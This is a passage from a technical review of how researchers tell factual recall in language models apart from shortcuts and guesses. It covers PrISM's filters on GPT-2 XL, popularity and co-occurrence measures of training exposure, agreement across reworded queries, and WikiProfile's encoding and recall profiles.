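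| Page-view score | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Not in the count | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| All | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

About 478 queries, or 40% of the set, are left as possible exact recall. Some of these may still be lucky guesses.

The filters flagged 47% of the queries about little-viewed subjects, only slightly more than the 41% they flagged among the others. If GPT-2 XL had stored almost nothing about the little-viewed subjects, nearly all its correct answers about them should come from shortcuts or luck, and a sensitive filter should flag many more of them. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the 193 unflagged queries contain cues that the filters missed. Alternatively, the model may have stored more about obscure subjects than their page views suggest.

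The paper's percentage for the name filter is wrong. According to a footnote, the filter could be applied to 205 queries about people and flagged 92.5% of them, but the paper's own counts (155 plus 20) add up to 175 flagged queries, or 85.4%. Either rate leaves few unflagged queries about people, and by the paper's counts a researcher who wanted only those would have about 30. The other 1,004 queries had no name test.

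### What happens when noise hides the subject

The filters look for cues in the model's output. As a separate check, Saynova and colleagues added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and measured how much of the answer's original probability disappeared:

$$\text{TE}_{\text{norm}}(o) = \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{P_{\text{clean}}(o)}$$

If noise reduces the probability of "Sweden" from 0.60 to 0.10, the normalised total effect is 0.83. An answer that follows from the wording should have a value close to zero. Across the known queries, the rank correlation between this value and the prompt flag was −0.41. Flagged answers therefore tend to depend less on the subject, but the correlation is moderate, and many of them must still have lost a good deal of probability. Some researchers use the drop itself as the label instead of the flag.

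The total effect was negative for 22 queries, meaning that the correct answer became more probable when noise hid the subject from the model. The prompt filter had flagged 18 of these queries and the name filter two. In one group, the query ends with "is affiliated with the religion of" and the answer is always "Islam". In another, the query says that the language spoken in a place "is a mixture of", and the answer is "English" or "German". The wording alone seems to be enough to produce these answers. Causal tracing has nothing to explain in such a query, because the noise removed no probability that a restored state could bring back.

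In another 37 queries, the probability fell by less than 40%. One ends with "professionally plays the sport of ice", where the answer is "hockey", and another ends with "expertise is in the field of quantum", where the answer is "physics".

### How "ice" got into the query

CounterFact's facts and wordings come from Wikidata and ParaRel, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes, but researchers often measured GPT-2 XL on text longer than the dataset's templates. Meng and colleagues gave the model a template with the subject filled in and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. If the text named the correct object before any other capitalised word, they kept it and used everything before the object as the query.

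For a hockey player, the template ends with "plays the sport of". If GPT-2 XL continues with "ice hockey", the cut falls between the two words and "ice" becomes part of the query. Almost any model of English will then predict "hockey", whoever the player is.

GPT-2 XL may still know the fact. It produced "ice" after reading the player's name, and it may have recalled his sport then. But the experiment measures the prediction of the next token, "hockey", when "ice" is already in the text and the name can add little. A researcher looking for recall would need to examine the prediction of "ice" instead.

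The same procedure put the word "not" into eight of the queries. A simple remedy is to end every query where the template ends and accept that the model will sometimes continue with "the" or "a". PrISM does this and discards such continuations.

### Flags on facts that the model may know

The filters are based on the idea that models learn and follow such cues. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested this idea for surnames, using training data that linked each surname to an attribute and varying how reliably the surname determined it. When the link was strong, the models tended to give the matching attribute to people who did not appear in the training data. Methods for detecting invented answers also became less accurate as the link grew stronger.

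That experiment concerns people the model has stored nothing about. When the training data did cover a person, the cue and the stored fact can each lead to the right answer, and a flag doesn't show which one the model used.

The prompt filter is especially imprecise here because its result does not depend on who the subject is. GPT-2 XL's answer for Balo Windhair shows that "Canada" is among the model's top ten answers when a pronoun replaces the subject in "[X] has a citizenship of". With that wording, the filter will flag a correct answer about any Canadian, however much the model knows about them. Common answers are more likely to appear in the top ten, so the filter removes more facts about large, often-mentioned countries than about small ones, and the remaining facts are not a fair sample of what the model has stored.

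The name filter has a different weakness. It relies on the assumption that a model completing "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" will respond to the sound of the name. But a model that has stored the fact about the author could retrieve it here and answer "Sweden" for that reason. The filter would then count the recalled fact as evidence against recall. This risk is greater for better-known people, because a model is more likely to have stored facts about them.

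Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, found that a language model can guess a nationality well by recalling people. The system asks a model for famous people with the same or a similar name and takes a vote among their nationalities. It chose the right one of 99 countries for 81.7% of names, well above the methods that asked for the nationality directly. This shows that a name can lead to a country through stored facts about individuals. Even a genuine shortcut may work this way, since a model could place an unknown Tanaka in Japan because it has stored facts about several famous people called Tanaka. The result does not show what GPT-2 XL does with the sentence about common names, because the prompts explicitly request famous people and the models are much newer than GPT-2 XL.

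Testing first names and surnames separately, as Poerner and colleagues did, makes it less likely that the model will recall a particular person during the name filter. Many people are called Astrid, although a rare surname may still lead the model to recall its most famous bearer. A researcher could also run the filter on other people with the same first name or surname. If the model connects Sweden with "Astrid Lindgren" but not with the other Astrids and Lindgrens, the flag probably reflects what the model has learned about the author herself.

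False flags do limited harm to PrISM's exact recall set, because they remove valid examples without adding wrong ones. Saynova and colleagues wanted clean examples of each kind of answer and did not try to classify every query. The same errors matter more for the CounterFact audit, because the 338 flagged queries about popular subjects may include many facts the model recalled.

### Shortcuts that the filters miss

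The best evidence that the filters miss shortcuts comes from the invented subjects, about whom the model cannot have stored anything. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about them that no filter flagged. PrISM contains 8,352 confident answers about invented subjects that involve exactly one kind of cue. If both figures count the same units, the filters missed about one in six confident answers about invented subjects, excluding those with several cues.

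Of the 1,771 answers, 938 concern which country or region has an invented town as its capital. The name filter checks whether something is a common name for a person, so it does not apply to towns. It does apply to another 790 answers, which concern birthplace and citizenship, but no filter caught GPT-2 XL associating the invented Adolphe Trudeau with Quebec, for example. Most of the remaining 43 seem to depend on a resemblance to someone or something real. The model gave philosophy as the field of Nina Schopenhauer and anthropology as that of Roch Chagnon, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. It also connected titles containing "Berserk" with Japan, where the manga *Berserk* comes from.

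The prompt filter fails when a template is ambiguous. GPT-2 XL gave London as the place where an invented band, Oasis of Prejudice, was founded. When "It" replaced the band's name, the model mostly completed the same templates with years, so London was not in the list and the answer passed the filter.

A name and a template's wording may also together give away an answer that neither gives away alone. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) points out that "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, so the name alone leaves several possibilities. A template might favour one of these countries just enough to decide between them. The filters test the name and the wording separately, so they could miss this case if the answer isn't in the top ten for either test.

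Even Thomas Ong is a less certain example of recall than his record suggests. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, and a model could guess his citizenship from it. The name filter found nothing when it tested "Thomas Ong" as a whole, but it did not test "Ong" alone, which might have given a different result. The other evidence that GPT-2 XL has stored a fact about him is his page-view score of 1,418, not far above the cut-off of 1,000.

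## Estimating exposure to a fact in training

Wikipedia page views are an indirect measure of a model's exposure to a fact, because they count visits to a page rather than mentions in the training text. Researchers who can search that text can count how often it mentions the subject, or the subject and object together. These counts reflect exposure more closely, but they do not show how the model arrived at a correct answer.

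### Four measures on one example

Suppose a model's training text has 10,000 paragraphs, 500 of which mention Sweden. Ebba Tornell, a little-known poet, and Nils Averlund, a famous businessman who has worked in many countries, both come from Sweden. All names and numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Ebba Tornell | Nils Averlund |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 600 | 50,000 |
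| Paragraphs that mention the subject | 10 | 400 |
| Paragraphs that mention the subject and Sweden | 8 | 40 |
| The same number divided by what chance would produce | 16 | 2 |

Page views measure a subject's popularity and require no access to the training text. The number of times the subject is mentioned shows how much text about the person, on any topic, the model could have been trained on. Co-occurrence also takes the answer into account, because it is the number of passages that contain both the subject and the object. This measure depends on passage length, since a long document can mention a person and a country without connecting them.

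The last row compares co-occurrence with the number of shared paragraphs that would arise if subject and object were scattered independently through the text:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{n_{s,o}}{n_s \, n_o / N}$$

Here $n_s$, $n_o$ and $n_{s,o}$ are the numbers of paragraphs with the subject, the object and both, and $N$ is the total number of paragraphs. For Tornell, chance would produce 10 × 500 / 10,000 = 0.5 paragraphs with both, and the text has 8, so the ratio is 16. For Averlund, chance would produce 20 and the text has 40, so the ratio is 2.

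Averlund has more page views, mentions and co-occurrences, but Tornell has the higher ratio. A researcher who used a cut-off of 1,000 page views would keep Averlund and drop Tornell, even though eight of the ten paragraphs about Tornell mention Sweden. None of the four measures counts the paragraphs that state where the person was born. For example, the eight paragraphs that mention Sweden could all be reviews of Tornell's poems in Swedish newspapers.

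### Page views and PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) made Wikipedia page views a common stand-in for exposure. The researchers built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 Wikidata relations, because existing question sets mostly asked about well-known subjects. They did not search the training text because identifying every person and place in billions of tokens takes a great deal of computation, and the results can be noisy. OpenAI had also not released GPT-3's training data. Finally, Mallen and colleagues wanted a measure that anyone could look up from the question alone.

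The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 davinci-003 and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model. Popularity therefore changes the odds of a correct answer but is a poor predictor of whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Davinci-003 still correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects.

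The exception was questions about a subject's country, where accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity in any model. Mallen and colleagues take this as a sign that models often exploit clues in the question, since a clue in a name works as well for an obscure subject as for a famous one. Anyone choosing relations for a test set can treat a flat trend as a warning of a shortcut, but not as proof, because accuracy would also be high and flat if the model had stored nearly all the facts.

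Saynova and colleagues turned this gradual trend into a rule for exact fact recall by setting a cut-off of 1,000. Mallen and colleagues had used popularity thresholds to decide when a model should look up an answer. A mistake there causes at most one wrong or needless search, whereas a mistake in PrISM mislabels the answer. The cut-off separates a subject with a score of 900 from one with 1,100, though they hardly differ. The views also date from 2019, the year OpenAI released GPT-2 XL, so they can reflect interest that arose after OpenAI collected the training text.

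### Counting documents

At about the same time, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training text itself in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of training data, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question of where Dante was born, they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

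Accuracy rose steeply with this count. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both entities and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy also correlated with the number of documents containing the question's subject and with the number containing the answer. But both correlations disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This matters for cases like Averlund's, where a text can mention a person often but rarely alongside the answer.

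People, unlike the models, did best on the questions with the fewest documents mentioning both the subject and the answer, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they sampled 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted every such document for those questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many such documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. Having more of these documents in training therefore seems to cause the higher accuracy.

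Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions for which they found no shared document, because a count of zero probably meant that the entity linker had failed. This is a problem for test sets like PrISM, because a correct answer with no shared document is what a shortcut or a lucky guess should produce. A researcher who wants to find those cases would need to check the zeros instead of discarding them.

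### Names, nicknames and pronouns

Estimates of exposure depend on what counts as a mention. A text can refer to the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, as "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", while "Buffalo" can also mean the city or the animal. To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated mentions across the whole English Wikipedia using editors' links, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on this text, so they know which passages each model processed and when.

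For 66% to 80% of the entities they tested, their search found more correct passages than exact string searches did. At least 97% of its passages remained correct as they retrieved more per entity, while the figure for two kinds of string search fell to 84% and 27%. Adding nicknames to a string search made it worse, because the extra noise outweighed the extra matches. Another language model judged which passages were correct, so the figures depend on its reliability.

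Gottesman and colleagues used PopQA to compare five measures of exposure to a fact: the number of passages containing the subject, the answer, or both, and the page views of the subject and of the answer. The number of passages containing both correlated most strongly with accuracy. This held for their model, which was trained only on Wikipedia, and for models with broader training data.

Even an accurate count of a fact's appearances in training does not determine whether a model knows it. Between checkpoints saved during training, the model learned some facts that had appeared in fewer than ten passages and forgot some that had appeared in more than a thousand. How the entities were mentioned also seemed to matter. Among facts whose two entities appeared together in more than a thousand passages, those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of training steps in which both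 entities were explicitly named.

### When rare facts seem easier

*LMEnt* counts passages but ignores how often subject and answer appear apart. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) argues that this matters, because a model should find it easier to connect two names that appear mostly together. The researchers trained models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters and searched 2.3 billion paragraphs of their training text for 12,468 facts from ParaRel. They scored each fact by

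$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

where each $P$ is a share of all paragraphs. The fraction is the ratio from the example above, and the formula multiplies its logarithm by plain co-occurrence. The paper calls this mutual information, although it is only one of the terms that make up that quantity. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.0022 for Tornell and 0.0028 for Averlund. His lead shrinks from five times as many shared paragraphs to a score 1.25 times as high.

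For the 13-billion-parameter model, a linear fit of accuracy to plain co-occurrence explained 68.5% of the variation between groups of facts with similar counts. Using the new score raised this to 84.0%, and a further adjustment for model size raised it to 84.4%. Predictions for single facts improved less. Their mean squared error fell from 0.060 to 0.051, and the lower value corresponds to a typical error of about 23 percentage points in a fact's accuracy.

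The paper presents four facts that plain co-occurrence predicts badly. Accuracy is an average over 20 wordings with 20 answers each, and the ratios are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Subject and object | Paragraphs with the subject | Paragraphs with both | Ratio to chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC, Budapest | 398 | 172 | about 1,300 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu, Estonia | 307 | 160 | about 1,200 | 57.0% |
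| Paris, Europe | 20,902,571 | 3,761,610 | about 7 | 4.3% |
| Ohio, Columbus | 11,894,303 | 1,210,957 | about 63 | 19.3% |

The ratio is much higher for the two well-answered facts than for the other two. The paper's own score does not separate them this way, because it multiplies the ratio by the co-occurrence count. That count is about 22,000 times as high for Paris and Europe as for Csepel SC and Budapest, so the score is still about 6,000 times as high. However, the ratio alone is unreliable when the counts are very small. If the text mentioned a third person only once, in a paragraph that also mentions Sweden, that person would have a ratio of 20 and rank above Tornell.

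The four cases are also doubtful evidence about memory. Csepel is a district of Budapest, and Liis is an Estonian first name, so a model could give both answers from the name. The researchers did not test for this. They note that for Paris the model tends to answer "France", which correctly completes "Paris is located in" but is not the recorded answer. Odd wordings can also lower the averages. For place of birth, accuracy was 21.5% with "was born and raised in" and 2.3% with "'s starting point was". Only Ohio looks like a plain failure to produce a frequent fact, and even that may be partly due to the wordings.

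### Predicting groups and predicting single facts

The strongest reported link between frequency and recall is in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025). The researchers tested OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents in which each fact's subject and object appear together. Late in training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

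That figure describes how recall changes with frequency overall. To test how well frequency predicts recall of single facts, Liu and colleagues chose the best frequency threshold for each language and predicted that OLMo would recall every fact above it and none below. For English, the threshold was 108 documents and the prediction was right for 82% of the facts. But OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts much earlier in training and improved little after that, so predicting that it recalls every fact would be nearly as accurate. Almost all the errors were facts above the threshold that OLMo missed, and only seven were facts below it that OLMo recalled.

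The best threshold classified 60% of the facts correctly in Spanish, 64% in French and 63% in Catalan. Liu and colleagues found that the model recalls some facts that are rare in these languages because the same facts appeared often in its English training data. This transfer is limited in scale and mostly involves relations between named entities. A count in the language of the query can therefore understate exposure. When languages share a script, a count can also overstate exposure in one of them, because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds both French and English documents.

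### Each fact needs its own mentions

Page views and subject mentions don't distinguish between facts about the same subject, so PrISM's cut-off treats a person's citizenship and place of death the same. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found signs that treating such facts alike is wrong. Li asked many models for the names of places and institutions and for the years they were founded or opened, and measured each one's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

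| Language editions | Correct names | Correct years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 points |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 points |

Prominence helped models recall names much more than years. Li suggests that every text about a famous bridge repeats its name but few give its opening year, and that models need enough mentions of each fact to recall it. This remains a hypothesis, because Li did not count the mentions, and the most prominent group has only 39 questions. It does fit another result, that models recalled the founding years of journals and universities better than those of equally prominent towns. Texts often give a town's founding year only in a section on local history.

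A test set that mixes relations should therefore not use one popularity threshold for all of them. A popularity score of 5,000 might make it likely that a model has stored a musician's nationality, but be little indication of whether it has stored where the musician's first band formed.

### Newer models and weaker frequency effects

The early studies used models trained on far less text than current ones. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models, including recent ones, on prompts that contradict a memorised fact. For example, a prompt states that London is the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital. An earlier study of Pythia and GPT-2 had found that models give the memorised answer more often for frequently mentioned countries.

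The effect was clear in 17 of the 31 models. It was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, where the correlations between a country's frequency and the choice of the memorised answer were 0.01 and 0.07. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have trained on enough text to store facts about even rarely mentioned countries firmly. Its developers report 36 trillion training tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, the frequency measure, which comes from general word counts, may poorly reflect how often each country appears in Qwen3's training data.

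The wording of the prompt may also play a part. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency group, so a trend across the groups would be hard to detect. When the researchers replaced the question with a sentence beginning "Of course", the model gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the base version of the model, before its final rounds of training, gave the memorised answer in 21% to 32% of cases and also showed no frequency effect.

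The result does not contradict the document counts, because the task measures which source a model tends to use, not whether it has stored the fact. However, the result suggests that a threshold chosen for GPT-2 XL may exclude many facts that a newer model has stored.

### The same count for facts and associations

All the counts above rise when the training text repeats a fact, but they also rise when it mentions the same two names together for any other reason. A paragraph that gives Averlund's birthplace adds one to his co-occurrence with Sweden, and so does a paragraph about a factory he owns there. A model trained on both could learn where he was born, or it could learn only a shortcut, that "Sweden" is a likely word after "Averlund". It would then answer "Sweden" to almost any question about him that calls for a country.

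Kandpal and colleagues checked how often a shared document states the fact by reading one document for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing useful. If the 40 paragraphs about Averlund followed the same pattern, about 13 would state where he was born.

Their retraining experiment also cannot show whether the model had learned a fact or an association. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes the statements of his birthplace and everything else that connects him with the city, so the drop in accuracy shows only that the model had learned its answers from those documents. A high ratio to chance does not help, because both the fact and the association are easier to learn when the names rarely appear apart.

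Wrong answers reveal more than correct ones about how co-occurrence in the training data affects recall. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics* (Elazar et al., 2022) estimates how co-occurrence counts affect models' predictions and concludes that the models rely partly on these shallow statistics. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge* (Kang and Choi, 2023) describes a co-occurrence bias, in which a model prefers a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer, and reports that larger models still have this bias.

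Suppose that 120 paragraphs mention Averlund with Norway, where his company is based, and only 40 mention him with Sweden, where he was born. A model that relies on this association will say that he was born in Norway, so the query will be excluded from the known subset. If his company were in Sweden, the model would answer correctly for the same reason, and the query would be included. Keeping only correct answers therefore removes the cases in which the association gives a wrong answer, but not those in which it happens to give the right one.

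Researchers could therefore choose better examples by counting how often the subject appears with other objects of the same type, then looking for queries that the model answers correctly even though a rival object appears more often. If the model answers "Sweden" for Averlund's birthplace even though 120 paragraphs mention him with Norway, a simple association with his name probably doesn't explain the answer. His Swedish-sounding name could still have given the answer away, so the test complements PrISM's filters. It also favours unusual facts, since most people appear most often with their own country.

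### Which measure to use

For a model with public training data, such as OLMo or Pythia, the best starting point is the number of passages that mention both the subject and the object of the fact, with names matched to entities as in *LMEnt*. The ratio of this count to the number expected by chance is also worth recording, as is the count for the most frequent rival answer. Reading a sample of the passages gives an estimate of how many state the relation.

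A low count is more informative than a high one, which shows only that the model could have learned the fact. If a careful search that covers other spellings and languages finds no passage connecting Tornell with Sweden, a correct answer about her birthplace probably comes from her name or from luck.

When the training data are closed, researchers can estimate exposure from counts in public corpora. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each question in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. For GPT-3, they scaled up counts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages linked on Reddit. OpenWebText is modelled on GPT-2's unreleased training data, so its counts could also replace page views for GPT-2 XL, the model for which PrISM's cut-off matters here.

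Page views are a reasonable measure when even this is too much work. On 78 of Li's questions, they correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly, and adding the number of language editions did not improve the prediction. The correlation is higher than the 0.4 for PopQA partly because averaging over many models reduces the noise from any single one. Page views work best for ranking facts within one relation, where a researcher can compare the top and bottom of the range and leave out the middle. Even the lowest page views in the range are weak evidence that a model like Qwen3 has not stored a fact, because it was trained on far more text than any of the public corpora in these comparisons contain.

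## Telling stored facts from guesses by repeated questions

Training counts and page views can show whether a model had the chance to learn a fact, but not whether a particular correct answer was a lucky guess. Suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of 100 people, and for another 1,000 people it guesses among ten equally likely cities. About 100 of those guesses will be right. The known subset will then contain about 200 queries, about half of them lucky guesses, and we can't tell from the answers which ones were guessed.

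Researchers have to vary something, because the most probable continuation of a repeated query is always the same. They can reword the query, sample several answers from the model's probabilities, compare the correct answer's score with those of alternatives, or put the query back into the text from which the model probably learned the fact.

### Agreement between wordings

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to measure whether models answer consistently when the wording changes. A guessed answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so new wording can easily change which answer ranks first. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so its answers have to be correct as well as consistent.

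Agreement across wordings is stronger evidence of a stored fact if the wordings are independent. If the model in the example above picked a new city at random for each of five wordings, it would name the right one every time for only one person in 100,000. But a model that has stored nothing about a person may answer London every time because London is a common birthplace. ParaRel's wordings also resemble each other. "[X] was created in", "[X], created in" and "[X], that was created in" count as three wordings, although a model is likely to respond to them similarly.

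### PrISM's rule of five wordings

Saynova and colleagues call an answer confident if it is among the model's three most probable continuations for at least five wordings of a fact. They treat it as a guess if it reaches the top three for only one wording. For example, GPT-2 XL's first choice after "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" was "Russia", but "Russia" was not in the top three for any other wording. The recorded answer is Berlin, so a guess in PrISM can be incorrect.

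The paper defines guesses in two ways. The main text defines a guess as any answer found under fewer than five wordings. The appendix procedure collects only answers found under exactly one wording, so answers found under two, three or four count as neither guesses nor stored facts. This gives a cleaner set of guesses.

A bigger problem is that the number five is fixed while the number of wordings varies. The last column of this table shows how often a guess would pass if it had an independent 20% chance (an invented figure) of reaching the top three under each wording.

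| Relation | Wordings | Share that must agree | Chance that a guess passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 5 | 100% | 0.03% |
| Capital of | 6 | 83% | 0.2% |
| Country of citizenship | 7 | 71% | 0.5% |
| Place of death | 8 | 63% | 1.0% |
| Field of work | 10 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Location of formation | 14 | 36% | 13.0% |
| Country of origin | 16 | 31% | 20.2% |

Under these assumptions, a guess about a country of origin is over 600 times as likely to pass as a guess about a place of birth. An average over PrISM's confident answers therefore combines relations for which guesses pass at very different rates.

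For places of birth, the rule may instead be too strict. All five wordings must agree, and one of them is "[X] originates from", which a model might well complete with a country even if it has stored the city. The filters for shortcuts make this worse, because when Saynova and colleagues collect examples of exact fact recall, they first drop every wording whose answer a filter flagged and then count the rest. One flagged wording therefore excludes a birthplace, while a country of origin can lose eleven wordings and still qualify.

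The rule also accepts answers that the model never ranks first. If London, Paris and Berlin were the top three answers under every wording, all three would count as confident, and the correct one could enter the exact recall set even though the model barely distinguished between them. Saynova and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at examples, and believe slightly different values would change little. For a more consistent standard, a researcher could require the answer to come first in a fixed share of the wordings, say 80%, and count near-identical wordings as one.

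### Drawing several answers

Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, but anyone can ask them the same question several times and let the answers vary. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, draw eight answers to each question, and another language model marks them. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are too vague to mark, or correct at a different level of detail, do not count. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5.

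Eight answers per question are enough to estimate percentages over the whole benchmark, which vary by less than half a point in either direction when Calderon and colleagues resample the answers. They are less reliable for a single question. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time will be right at least five times out of eight in about 17% of cases. Interpretability researchers need a label for each question, so they should draw more answers or set a higher threshold.

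Sampling shows how strongly the model prefers an answer under one wording, but not whether the wording caused that preference. Researchers therefore need both several samples and several wordings.

### Answers that rank first but never appear

A third approach is to score the correct answer against wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge for a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

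$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $S$ is the scoring method, and the bracket counts as 1 if the correct answer $a$ scores higher than the incorrect answer $\tilde a$. If a single correct answer scores higher than three of four incorrect ones, the value is 0.75. A value of 1 is hard to reach by luck when there are many incorrect answers.

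The result depends on how answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues used several scores based on the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the probability that the model labels it true. They also trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. To get plausible wrong answers, they sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model.

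The classifier ranked answers better than any of the output scores, by a relative margin of 40% on average. The margin was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct one by hand. For 9% of the questions, the classifier then ranked this added answer above every wrong one.

A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored a fact. A known subset only loses some examples as a result, but the problem is more serious for a researcher who uses wrongly answered queries as a comparison group of missing facts, because some of those facts may be stored.

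The 9% are not certain cases of recall either. Gekhman and colleagues chose the four relations because their answers are hard to guess, but a classifier could still learn, for instance, to prefer a spouse with the same surname. Even if the fact is stored, causal tracing is of little use when the model almost never gives the answer, because the method measures how far the answer's probability recovers.

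### Recreating the context in which the model learned the fact

Calderon and colleagues look for stored facts using the kind of text that models probably learned them from. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Purpose | Number | Form |
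|---|---|---|
| Test whether the fact is encoded | 2 | The Wikipedia passage up to the word before "Bobby Paterson", to be continued; the same passage ending in a question |
| Test whether the fact is known | 4 | Two wordings that ask for the bassist and two that ask for the band, without the passage |
| Test recognition | 4 | The same four questions with four answers to choose from |

A fact $f$ is encoded if at least one question from the first row passes, and known if all four from the second row do:

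$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

"Known" is therefore a much stricter standard here than in the known subset of an interpretability study, where one correct completion is enough.

The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, with and without reasoning (text that the model generates before its final answer). They never allowed reasoning in the encoding test, because the model might then work out the answer from other facts. The combinations give five profiles. The figures are percentages of facts.

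| Profile | Definition | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Encoded and known without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
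| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues report that such models still fail to recall 25–33% without reasoning (26–34% elsewhere in the paper). They conclude that these models err mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model passed each question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts, because encoding requires only one success out of two, but know only 66%, because knowing requires four out of four. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the two percentages would differ even if the passage didn't help.

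The pass rate also depends on the direction of the question. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both wordings that ask for the later entity in the passage, such as the bassist, for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, compared with 74% for the wordings that ask for the earlier entity, such as the band. Most interpretability studies state the subject and ask for the object, so the higher figure applies to them.

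Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's text with more natural ones and found no significant effect on overall success rates. But a model could answer correctly on 80% of the facts with each wording and still miss different facts, so this result doesn't justify testing only one wording of each fact.

### Rare facts and popular ones

Results on the benchmark also weaken the case for using page views to decide what a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the first group and 99.5% of the second. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% in the first group and 84.6% in the second, a much wider gap. If the test for encoding is sound, excluding facts from rarely viewed pages would discard many that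 such a model has stored.

The gap in encoding is small partly because neither figure can rise above 100%. Unpopular facts fail on encoding 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but fail on recall only 2.4 times as often (36.7% against 15.4%). So popularity is still related to whether a fact is stored. In the smaller Gemma models, the gap in encoding is also large in percentage points.

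### Whether WikiProfile's facts are hard to guess

A long passage helps a model recall a fact, but it also gives the model more to guess from. The method therefore depends on facts that the model cannot guess from the passage.

Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do the screening. It first chose objects that should require specific knowledge, then checked them using three further prompts. About 36% of the candidates passed these checks. One of the prompts tells Gemini to reject answers that common sense or an educated guess could supply. Its examples include a passage on the Strait of Hormuz, where the strait's Persian name makes "Iran" too easy to guess. After writing the questions, Gemini used another prompt to check each pair in both directions, partly for answers that were too easy to guess, and this check removed 31.5% of the facts.

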